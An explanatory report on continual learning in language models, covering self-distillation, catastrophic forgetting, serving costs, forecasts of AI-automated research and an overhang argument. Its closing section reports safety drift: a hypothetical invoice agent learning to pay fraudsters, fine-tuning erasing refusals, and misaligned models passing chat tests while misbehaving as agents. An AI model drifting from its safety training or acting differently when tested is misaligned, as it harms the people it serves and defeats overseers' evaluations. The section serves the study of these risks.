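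*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) takes the idea further by giving a model regular offline periods. Before a fast block updates, the method adds a small set of new weights to a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the fast block has learned. After the update, the model generates practice material that mixes its old and new knowledge, and trains on the best of it. Google calls this dreaming, but it changes the model's weights, while Anthropic's feature of the same name edits notes. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a model using the method learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Google's experiments included an open model with 8 billion parameters, so the scale had hardly changed in the year since Hope.

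### Learning from its own answers

Self-distillation fine-tuning needs no new architecture, so a company could use it on a model it already has. Shenfeld and colleagues use in-context learning to make one model both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the task and a worked example, while the student's contains only the task.

Suppose the example is an invoice on which the manager has converted pallets to boxes. The student tries an invoice of the same kind without seeing the manager's work. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token. Training then moves the student towards the teacher. In the paper's theory, it reduces

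D = E[log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

Here x is the task, c is the example, and y is an answer from the student. The first probability is the student's, the second is the teacher's, and E is the average over the student's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from a variant that measures the difference in the opposite direction.

Ordinary fine-tuning would make the model copy the manager's answer word for word, including phrasing that has nothing to do with pallets. Self-distillation corrects the model's own answers, so much less has to change. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them when it acted as the teacher and was given the relevant example. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did (0.68 versus 1.26 on a standard measure of distance). *Learning without Overwriting* (2026)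 supports this explanation with a mathematical model in which ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct answers towards zero wherever they conflict with the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, did not mention the new facts but required the model to use them.

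| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| More training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beats the other ways of changing the weights, but a model with fixed weights did slightly better when given the right article. So for facts, the benefit of changing the weights is that nobody has to find the article.

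Self-distillation also did well on skills, which are a better test of the method. A single model learned in turn to answer science questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, and it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Self-distillation still caused some forgetting, and it needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also worked poorly for large changes, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it had never done so.

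Self-distillation worked better in larger models. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak a teacher and did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. At 7 billion parameters, self-distillation was 4 points ahead, and at 14 billion it was 7 points ahead. Frontier models are far better at learning from examples, so they should make better teachers, although nobody has published a test on one. The failures in *Denser ≠ Better* are a reason for caution. According to *iSDFT* (2026), a possible weakness of the original method is that it has the student copy the teacher completely, even where a smaller change would do.

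### How far the trials are from a frontier model

Patel's estimate of roughly 5 trillion parameters for a leading model gives a rough idea of the distance still to cover.

| Method | Largest model in the trials | A 5-trillion-parameter model is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Titans, original paper | 760 million | 6,600 times |
| Hope, trained from scratch | 1.3 billion | 3,800 times |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | 1,700 times |
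| Hope, adapted from Llama 3 | 8 billion | 600 times |
| Google's sleep method | 8 billion | 600 times |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | 360 times |
| A model editing its own weights | 27 billion | 190 times |

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the November 2026 experiment in the last row. Researchers gave an open model its own weights, some marked answers to maths problems and a workspace for writing code, but no training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The trial is the largest in the table, but it provides the least evidence about continual learning because every session started again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated.

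GPT-6 Astra has also edited other models' weights. It raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of that model's weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

AI companies may have run larger trials in private. Cursor updates a model on data pooled from its users, which shows that shared updates can work in a real product. But nobody has published a large model that keeps learning separately for each customer.

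Size may be the less serious part of the shortfall, since Lampinen's argument and the self-distillation results both suggest that larger models will do better. The number of updates is a bigger unknown. The published trials mostly involve a handful of languages or skills, while an agent that learned every working day would go through about 250 updates a year. If each update destroyed a fraction f of the model's old abilities, the share left after n updates would be

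(1 − f)ⁿ

If each update cut a model's performance by 0.1%, 78% would remain after 250 updates, or one each working day for a year. If each cut it by 1%, only 8% would remain. Real losses might level off, or rehearsal might repair them. But most tests can't detect a loss of 0.1%, so a method could look safe after three updates and still seriously degrade a model within a year.

It may be better for a model to forget some old information than to preserve everything. Rice Business describes research in which systems with larger memories became worse at learning new information when computing power was limited, but selective forgetting kept them able to learn.

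### A copy for every customer

Suppose an AI company solves the learning problem for a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. If every customer's agent learns different things and all its weights can change, every customer needs a separate copy, and a thousand customers need 16 terabytes.

LoRA makes the personal part much smaller. It leaves a large table of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

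W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. If that ratio holds throughout the model, each customer's add-on takes about 63 megabytes.

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When many customers use the same weights, one read serves them all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights for each user would prevent this sharing. Losing it would cost more than storing the extra weights.

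The table gives a simplified example with 100 customers. It assumes that each chip reads 3.2 terabytes a second and that the only delay comes from reading weights. The third row uses the proportion of weights that changed in one of Tandon and colleagues' models, 88 million out of 760 million.

| What each customer has | Weights to read for one token each | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
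| The shared model only | 16 GB | 20,000 |
| The shared model and a 63 MB add-on | 22 GB | 14,400 |
| A separate copy of 12% of the weights | 199 GB | 1,600 |
| A separate copy of everything | 1,600 GB | 200 |

Serving separate copies of the model makes each token a hundred times as expensive, while small add-ons avoid most of that extra cost. The methods that change the most weights are the most expensive to serve. Almost all of Hope's weights, for example, can change during use. An add-on could probably hold the wholesaler's pricing scheme, but perhaps not the kind of new expertise that Byrnes has in mind.

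A large company can use a private copy of a model enough to keep its chips busy. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that businesses will be early customers, and notes that a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. It also predicts early use for updates that a developer can compute once and share with everyone, such as those that keep a model current with the news. The wholesaler, which has only one agent, would have to rely on an add-on.

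### What more effort could fix

Serving costs are an engineering problem. Better software can handle many add-ons at once, and chips keep getting cheaper. Lampinen observes that the model size needed for a given level of ability keeps shrinking, which makes personal updates cheaper. Testing the existing methods on models a hundred times larger mainly takes money and computing power. Companies could check each update against old tasks and undo any that did damage, though they would also have to repeat safety tests as the model changes.

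Getting a model to choose what to learn may require a new idea. Self-distillation learns from expert demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations or unreliable examples to future work. At the wholesaler, the manager sometimes corrects an invoice wrongly, and many useful lessons come without any correction. Liu told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. With present methods, people have to do both.

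It is also unclear whether knowledge in the weights will be available when the agent needs it. Lampinen (2025) tested what he calls latent learning, which means picking up information that has no use now but will matter for a later task. Models that had learned only through their weights did well on standard tests but consistently failed the latent learning tests, and only models that could also retrieve past experiences did well on both. The clerk might notice a supplier's new address while checking quantities and remember it when a parcel goes missing, but an agent trained on the same invoices might have the address in its weights and still fail to use it.

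Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers may only need to combine existing techniques, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when it needs them, and later trains on the useful ones. The remaining work would then be mostly engineering, which more researchers, chips and AI assistance should speed up. Or AI systems may need to learn at every timescale at once, as brains do, without a sharp boundary between context and weights. Hope is an early attempt at this. Behrouz told an investor that Hope might be enough for continual learning, but that he doubted it.

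An experiment could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could combine notes, retrieval and self-distillation in one large open model, give it a job with private rules, and update it several hundred times. If it kept improving and retained its old abilities, the main remaining obstacles would be cost and reliability. If it stopped improving after a few dozen updates, even with carefully chosen data and plenty of computing power, the case that something fundamental is missing would be much stronger than it is now.

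## Turning research speed into dates

If language models lack something fundamental, a forecaster has to predict when someone will discover it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that if AI needs a new paradigm, the wait depends on how big a change that means. LeCun, for example, thinks general AI may come from deep learning but not from language models. That implies an advance about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old.

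Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual mathematical form,

chance of nothing new after t more years = a / (a + t)

Here a is the number of years since the last advance. The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the wait between two advances, so there is a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of that wait. If it does, the nine years since the transformer are at least three-quarters of the wait, and the next advance is at most three years away. The chance of an advance that big is 50% within nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16.

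Alexander concludes that even people who expect a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about when others expect language models to succeed without one. But if a is nine years, the same formula also gives a 25% chance that no new paradigm arrives for at least another 27 years.

### Where to start the clock

Using catastrophic forgetting as the starting point gives much later dates. Researchers have known about it since 1989, so a is 37. The chance of a solution is then 25% within about 12 years and 50% within 37, or by 2063. Because the formula has only one input, the forecast depends entirely on which starting point the forecaster chooses.

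The case for starting in 1989 is that people have been trying to solve the problem ever since without fully succeeding. But for most of that time they worked with small networks, and if Lampinen is right that small networks made forgetting look worse than it is, many of those years are poor evidence about today's models. The case for starting in 2017 is that it reflects how often the whole field makes a big advance. But the next big advance might not involve learning from experience. If there is only an even chance that it will, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12%. Someone who thinks notes and harnesses are the right approach could start in 2023, when researchers began giving agents stores of lessons and skills, and get a 25% chance of another advance within a year.

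Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law implies. Researchers use up the easy discoveries, but more researchers also join the field, and he thinks these effects usually cancel out. But AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will add to the workforce. He also expects companies to adopt a new method quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

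That last point is less convincing for continual learning. Alexander himself expects companies to avoid new paradigms as long as scaling up the old one keeps working, and Javed says his own method would make results worse at first. The right idea could therefore exist for years before anyone tries it at full scale.

### Faster research

Lindy's law gives estimates in years of research at the past pace. If AI speeds up the work, the same research will take less calendar time. The calculations here are illustrations, not forecasts.

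Suppose that closing the gap would take nine years at the old pace. If research runs at a steady double speed, it takes 4.5 years. If research starts at double speed and the speed itself doubles every year, the amount of old-pace work done after T years is

2 × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

This reaches nine after about two years. The table repeats the calculation for the other starting points, using the wait that Lindy's law gives for a 50% chance.

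| Start of the clock | Years of work at the old pace | Years at a steady double speed | Years if speed starts at double and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with stored lessons, 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1989 | 37 | 18.5 | 3.8 |

The longest and shortest waits differ by 34 years at the old pace, but by less than three years if research keeps accelerating. This explains why people who expect rapid acceleration spend so little time arguing about how hard continual learning is. For them, the important question is whether the acceleration will continue and apply to this problem.

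If, as in Kwa's example, AI can't help with half of the work, but does the rest four times faster, the whole job runs at

1 / (½ + ½ × ¼) = 1.6

times the old speed, and the nine years become 5.6. METR (2026) uses a less restrictive formula from economics, called Cobb–Douglas, to estimate how faster coding affects research:

Y = qₙ^β × qₒ^(1−β)

Y is research output, qₙ is the amount of code researchers produce, qₒ is their other output, and β is the share of their time spent coding. If β is one half and code output quadruples while their other output stays the same, research output doubles. That is a little better than 1.6 because, under this formula, researchers can substitute extra code for some of their other work. For instance, they might run five rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

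The two formulas diverge as coding gets faster. With coding a hundred times faster, Cobb–Douglas gives a tenfold speed-up of research, so nine years of work take 11 months. If half the work can't speed up, the same work still takes four and a half years. Research on continual learning probably falls somewhere between. Agents can test many more methods in simulated offices, but if a method has to be tested for six months in a real office, faster coding won't shorten that test.

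Forecasters have added acceleration to a model before. In 2020 Cotra estimated when general AI would arrive from the computing power it would take to train a network like the human brain. Tom Davidson later added the possibility that AI would improve itself, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043 (Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). More recent data on the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms then moved Davidson's dates to the late 2020s or early 2030s (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Correcting the inputs changed the date about as much as adding self-improvement had.

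### The forecast of 10 November

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed method for turning research speed into dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in the project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

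The group's model tracks two skills, coding and research taste. Coding determines how quickly a company can set up experiments. Research taste is the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. Better coding and taste lead to better algorithms, which lead to AI with better coding and taste. Computing power for experiments limits how fast this loop can run, and good ideas get harder to find.

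The dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the typical run of the group's December 2025 version, each doubling took 20% longer than the last when only taste improved. In 38% of runs, each doubling took less time than the last. The table above assumes that every doubling takes one year, which is between these cases.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, prompted the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They then used several methods to get a date.

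| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the relationship between capability scores and research speed | July or December 2027 |
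| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

In the last method, the group runs its model many times with different settings and keeps only the runs in which AI is giving the right amount of help by November 2026. If the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the group gets a later date, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs that match November alone.

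The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several rely on information about a single company, Anthropic. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. An error that large is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model less, and the February date comes from its least typical runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledged that the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would change the overall result.

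Zvi is more cautious. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The slower growth that Naam found in real work at OpenAI is another reason for caution.

### How the model handles a missing ability

The AI Futures Project's model has no separate component for continual learning, so the gap can affect the date only indirectly. If agents that don't learn on the job are less useful to researchers, they speed up research less, and the model gives a later date. But extending a trend assumes that whatever holds agents back today will keep shrinking at the same rate. If continual learning turned out to be much harder than the rest, the trend would flatten without any sign of this in the earlier data. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, made a similar point in the project's August update,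 saying that the trend already reflects agents' poor judgement and unreliable behaviour but could slow if these improve less quickly than technical skill.

The forecasters allow for such problems by adjusting the model's results by hand. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he had seen AI overcome one supposed limitation after another, but thought continual learning and data efficiency were the two most likely to be real. He wouldn't have been surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. He also thought human-level learning might be only a few years away, and that AI might automate research without it. Companies could train on the experience of every deployed agent, update the weights regularly, give agents enormous file systems for their notes, and quickly build practice environments for new skills. Once research had sped up, he expected new paradigms to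 follow soon.

In a comment on that forecast on the AI Futures Project's blog, he guessed that researchers would have mostly solved continual learning by January 2029 or 2030, but called this very uncertain. His median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was then 2031, so he expected continual learning to come first. After the move to 2027, continual learning would have to arrive within months to still come first. Otherwise, AI would replace the best researchers before it could learn as they do.

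The November forecast also gives a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. That would include the work of Patel's video editor, so anyone who accepts this forecast should think the gap is about as likely to close, at least for practical purposes, in the next 13 months.

The date depends partly on when such a researcher arrives. Suppose again that nine years of work remain, and that research runs at twice its old speed until AI replaces the researchers, then at ten times the old speed. If that happens at the end of 2027, the gap closes in the autumn of 2028. If it happens at the end of 2030, people and their AI assistants will already have done eight of the nine years' work, and the gap closes early in 2031. If it never happens, the gap closes in the middle of 2031. With 37 years of work remaining, the gap closes in mid-2031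 if AI takes over at the end of 2027, and in 2045 if it never does. Automated research therefore makes the most difference to the forecasts of people who think the problem is hard. These dates assume that AI speeds up work on this problem as much as on any other, which is false if the circularity objection is right.

### A year of revisions

Less than a year before the November forecast, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back. Its forecast from the end of December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had delayed its "doom timeline".

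Most of that delay came from changes to the model rather than new evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes roughly two years of the largest shift, which was about five years, to a smaller benefit from AI before coding is fully automated. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and various revised estimates. In a separate check, Kokotajlo assumed that the length of coding tasks AI can complete grows exponentially at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one, which moved his date from 2029 to 2034.

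The forecasters then moved their dates earlier three times. The first three rows of the table give medians for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for automated programming. The last row is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to achieve.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
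| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Better results from coding agents explain much of the April revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used newer data on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling. But part of the revision came from Kokotajlo's judgement about what an Automated Coder must be able to do. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, keeping the required reliability at 80%.

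They also estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI was providing only 17% of the research speed-up they had predicted for that point. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

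In August the group added a method that doesn't depend on the length of tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that AI's benefit to programmers grows exponentially. If programmers now work U₀ times as fast with AI as without it, and the benefit doubles every d months, the time until they work U₁ times as fast is

T = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

The formula subtracts one because a speed of one means AI gives no benefit. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the benefit doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028.

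The result depends heavily on today's figure, which nobody knows well. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put the figure at four in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of two moves the date to May 2029, and starting from four moves it to September 2027. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

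The August forecasts differed most on how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland allowed for unknown flaws in the model and for data shortages, and did not reach 90% until October 2070. If some ability such as continual learning proves both essential and very hard, the Automated Coder will arrive in the later part of Lifland's range.

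If METR is right, the biggest change in December was partly a mistake. The forecasters had then reduced their estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. In November, they themselves estimated that the help from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Part of December's change did correct a real error, since the older model had ignored how software improvements get harder to find. But the same forecasters had moved their dates by years in both directions within 11 months, so the 2027 date could move by years again.

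### Deliberate slowdowns

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Before that, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though its authors call for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People in the industry want at least the option to slow down. A 2026 statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google.

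A slowdown could delay continual learning without stopping anyone's work on it. In the example with nine years of work, a rule that stopped research from accelerating beyond double speed would extend the wait from two years to 4.5. A complete one-year pause would extend it to three.

The effect would also depend on what the rule restricted. A limit on large training runs would delay methods that need a new model trained from scratch, as Javed's does. It would delay work on updating weights much less, because most published experiments on this use models with at most 14 billion parameters. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, to set the pace. A company could stay within such a limit while its agents got much better at learning on the job.

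### What should move the forecast

An observation favours a view if it was more likely under that view than under the others. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to the view that existing methods are nearly enough, then sees a result that is three times as likely if that view is right as if it's wrong. The odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance. Few of the observations in the table would justify a change that large by themselves, and their strengths are rough judgements.

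| Observation | View it would favour | How strongly | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning gain rises from one model to the next on the same test, with the same harness | Existing methods are nearly enough | Moderately, or strongly if the rise continues for a year and includes long jobs | Gains rose in two of three model families on short text games; no trend exists for long jobs |
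| A frontier model improves by updating its weights in use, through hundreds of updates, and keeps its old abilities | Existing methods are nearly enough if it uses ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation; a different algorithm if it needs a new design | Strongly against a wait of many years, whichever method it uses | Nobody has published one; small models have managed short series of updates |
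| AI invents a learning method that works better than the best human one | AI will do the research | Strongly, if people didn't supply the main idea | Two models given this kind of task achieved 15% and 2% of a human method's improvement; OpenAI credits AI with design contributions it hasn't described |
| Lessons from one task stop helping with different tasks, even as models improve in other ways | A different algorithm is necessary, or closing the gap will take many years | Moderately, or strongly if more practice and better notes don't help | Unclear; research agents start related problems faster but hardly improve their final solutions |

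How a frontier model updates its weights could support either of two opposing views. If a company kept an existing model learning for a year with self-distillation, Byrnes's prediction that retraining won't get far would look much weaker. If only a model with Sutton and Javed's step sizes could keep learning that long, they would have been right that today's models have an algorithmic gap. In both cases, the people who expected a wait of many years would have been wrong about the date.

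An invention by AI would be harder to recognise. Models are trained on almost all published research, so a method that looks new may combine ideas from obscure papers. Such a method would still help to close the gap, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can produce a new idea. The clearest evidence would be a method that specialists had not thought of and that kept working when other laboratories tried it on larger models.

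If none of these things happens, that is also evidence, and it is stronger when research is fast. At the old pace, another year without an advance raises the a in Lindy's law from nine to ten and hardly changes the forecast. If AI had taken over the research and was doing ten years' work in one, a year without an advance would raise a from nine to 19 and more than double the expected amount of work remaining. Such a year would support Byrnes far more than any of the years without one since 1989.

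## What depends on when the gap closes

The effects of closing the gap depend on what else AI can do by then, and on whether people have worked out how to supervise a model that keeps changing. Learning well from experience would do far more for a system that can already solve a Millennium Prize problem than it would have done for a 2023 agent, whose other abilities were fairly limited.

### The overhang argument

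*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that solving continual learning could cause a "step change" in ability just as models are becoming much more powerful anyway. The argument has four premises:

- AI's other abilities keep growing while learning lags.
- Learning multiplies those abilities, so it is worth more than one extra skill.
- Developers can add it at a bearable cost to models they already run.
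- It works well soon after it first works at all.

A toy calculation shows what the last premise adds to the argument. Suppose an agent's usefulness is K × L, where K is its general ability and L, between 0 and 1, is how fully it can adapt that ability to a particular job. K starts at 1 and doubles every year, while L rises from 0.2 to 1 over four years.

| How learning arrives | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
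|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once in year 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Gradually, with L rising about 50% a year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 16 |

Usefulness reaches 16 on both paths. On the gradual path it roughly triples every year, so employers and governments see what is coming. On the sudden path it doubles every year for three years, then rises tenfold in the next. If learning had arrived all at once in year 1, usefulness would also have risen tenfold, but only from 0.2 to 2, so a later arrival means a larger absolute jump.

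The first premise seems likely to hold for now. Whether the second holds depends on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, thought coding agents mostly failed because they were confused or bad at working independently, so learning on the job wouldn't have helped them much. Models have since improved greatly at both, so a lack of learning is now more likely to be what limits them. The third premise is doubtful if Javed is right that his method requires training a new model from scratch, but much more likely to hold if better notes or small add-ons are enough.

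People who accept the fourth premise can cite AI reasoning as an example. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, did so in a reply to Patel that Zvi reprinted. He thought continual learning was the sort of limitation that holds until someone discovers a "magic trick".

### Partial steps and quick imitators

Patel rejected the fourth premise in December 2025. He agreed that a laboratory that suddenly had a complete solution would take the whole market, but he expected one laboratory to release a first version that only half worked. Other laboratories would learn roughly how it worked by using it, and would soon copy it and improve it slightly. People had earlier predicted that chat users' data, or models that generate their own training material, would give one company a runaway lead, yet the leading companies kept overtaking one another. Patel suspected that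 rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies kept them level.

Events in 2026 fit this only partly. Memory features have improved in small steps, and researchers have published many of the methods for updating weights. But models abruptly got better at learning the rules of a small game, with GPT-6 Astra scoring far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models. Nobody has shown a comparable jump in learning a job over several months. Continual learning may arrive in parts, some of them suddenly.

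Patel's argument also depends on companies releasing what they have. A lab whose automated researchers found a good method could use it internally for months, and competitors can't reverse-engineer a product they have never seen. By August 2026, Patel was arguing that learning from use would discourage such secrecy. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June. If models learned mainly from their users, the company would have lost four months of experience by waiting.

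### Pooling what the copies learn

The strongest reason to expect a jump is that AI systems can share experience in a way people can't. If the wholesaler's agent learns how a freight company disguises its surcharges, all the copies at other firms could have the same information by the next morning. Patel called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thought a model that learned every job in the economy at once might become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve any further.

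Small experiments show that pooling experience works. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026), ten agents sharing a memory needed 50 questions each to match one agent given 500. The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes memory chips. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots whose successes and failures trained one shared set of weights. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which cut failures to about a twelfth. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the workspace. The robots were also repeating one task, whereas agents at thousands of firms would be doing different ones.

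Lessons from other users' agents help less as an agent gains its own experience. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents received such lessons on how to navigate websites. Agents with no experience of a site got 4.1 percentage points more steps right. The gain fell to 1.3 points for agents with experience of about half the relevant sites, and those with experience of nearly all of them did 0.13 points worse. In a coding experiment, agents did better with a pool of lessons that the software kept condensing than with one more than ten times as large that only grew. Some agents also applied other users' preferences, even when labels showed whose they were. The wholesaler's agent could likewise apply another firm's pallet rule.

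*WorkFactory* (2026) found that gains from training fell even more steeply with artificial office tasks. The first 5,000 training tasks raised a model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, by 447 points, while the last 35,000 added 13. These results support Patel's guess in December that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the millionth very little. Research may be different, because researchers keep facing problems that nobody has seen.

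In August Patel put more weight on the opposite effect. The best model attracts the most demanding work, learns the most from it and gets further ahead. Whether this produces a runaway lead depends on two quantities. Suppose a model's quality grows as nᵇ, where n is the number of copies at work, and a model q times as good as its rival attracts qˢ times as many users. If the leader now has r times as many copies as its rival, after one round it will have

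r′ = r^(b × s)

times as many. With twice as many copies and b × s = 0.5, the leader's advantage falls to 1.4 and then 1.2. With b × s = 2, it grows to 4 and then 16. Diminishing returns mean a small b, so the leader runs away only if customers are very quick to switch to a better model.

Patel also expects customers to become slower to switch, since leaving a model that knows the firm would be like dismissing an experienced employee. This lock-in makes s smaller in this calculation. It would raise prices, but it would also make it harder for the leader to take customers from the second and third companies. Lock-in would be weaker if models stored what they learned as text. In *EpiCon* (2026), stored experience from one system improved the results of systems with a different model or harness, so a customer could take its notes to another provider.

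Researchers could measure b directly by training the same model on the experience of a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand copies and seeing where the improvement levels off. If competitors match each new learning feature within a few months, and the leader's advantage doesn't widen after its models start learning from users, that supports Patel's December argument. If one company's lead keeps growing even though its competitors have similar chips and staff, pooled experience is a likely cause. If continual learning arrived suddenly, an agent's learning gain on long jobs would go from small to human-like in a single release.

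### Tests of a model that no longer exists

When a government institute tests a model with fixed weights, it tests the same model people will use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains why this would not be true of a model that keeps learning after release. Safety training and later learning change the same weights, and nothing keeps their effects separate.

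Before release, say, the wholesaler's agent refuses every test request to pay an invoice that has no purchase order. After release, staff often object to these refusals because someone placed the order by phone or the manager has already approved it, and they are nearly always right. If updates favour whatever satisfies the staff, the agent gradually learns that an objection means the payment is fine. Months later, it pays a fraudster who objects in the same way. Nobody has tampered with the agent, and its test report still shows that it refuses such payments.

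Experiments on fine-tuning suggest this is a realistic worry. According to *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a few passes through harmless training data can completely erase a model's refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. At that higher rate, a test of 100 questions would miss the problem about half the time if answers are independent (0.9932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51). In another experiment in the same review, further safety training made misaligned models look fine in chat tests, but they still misbehaved as agents.

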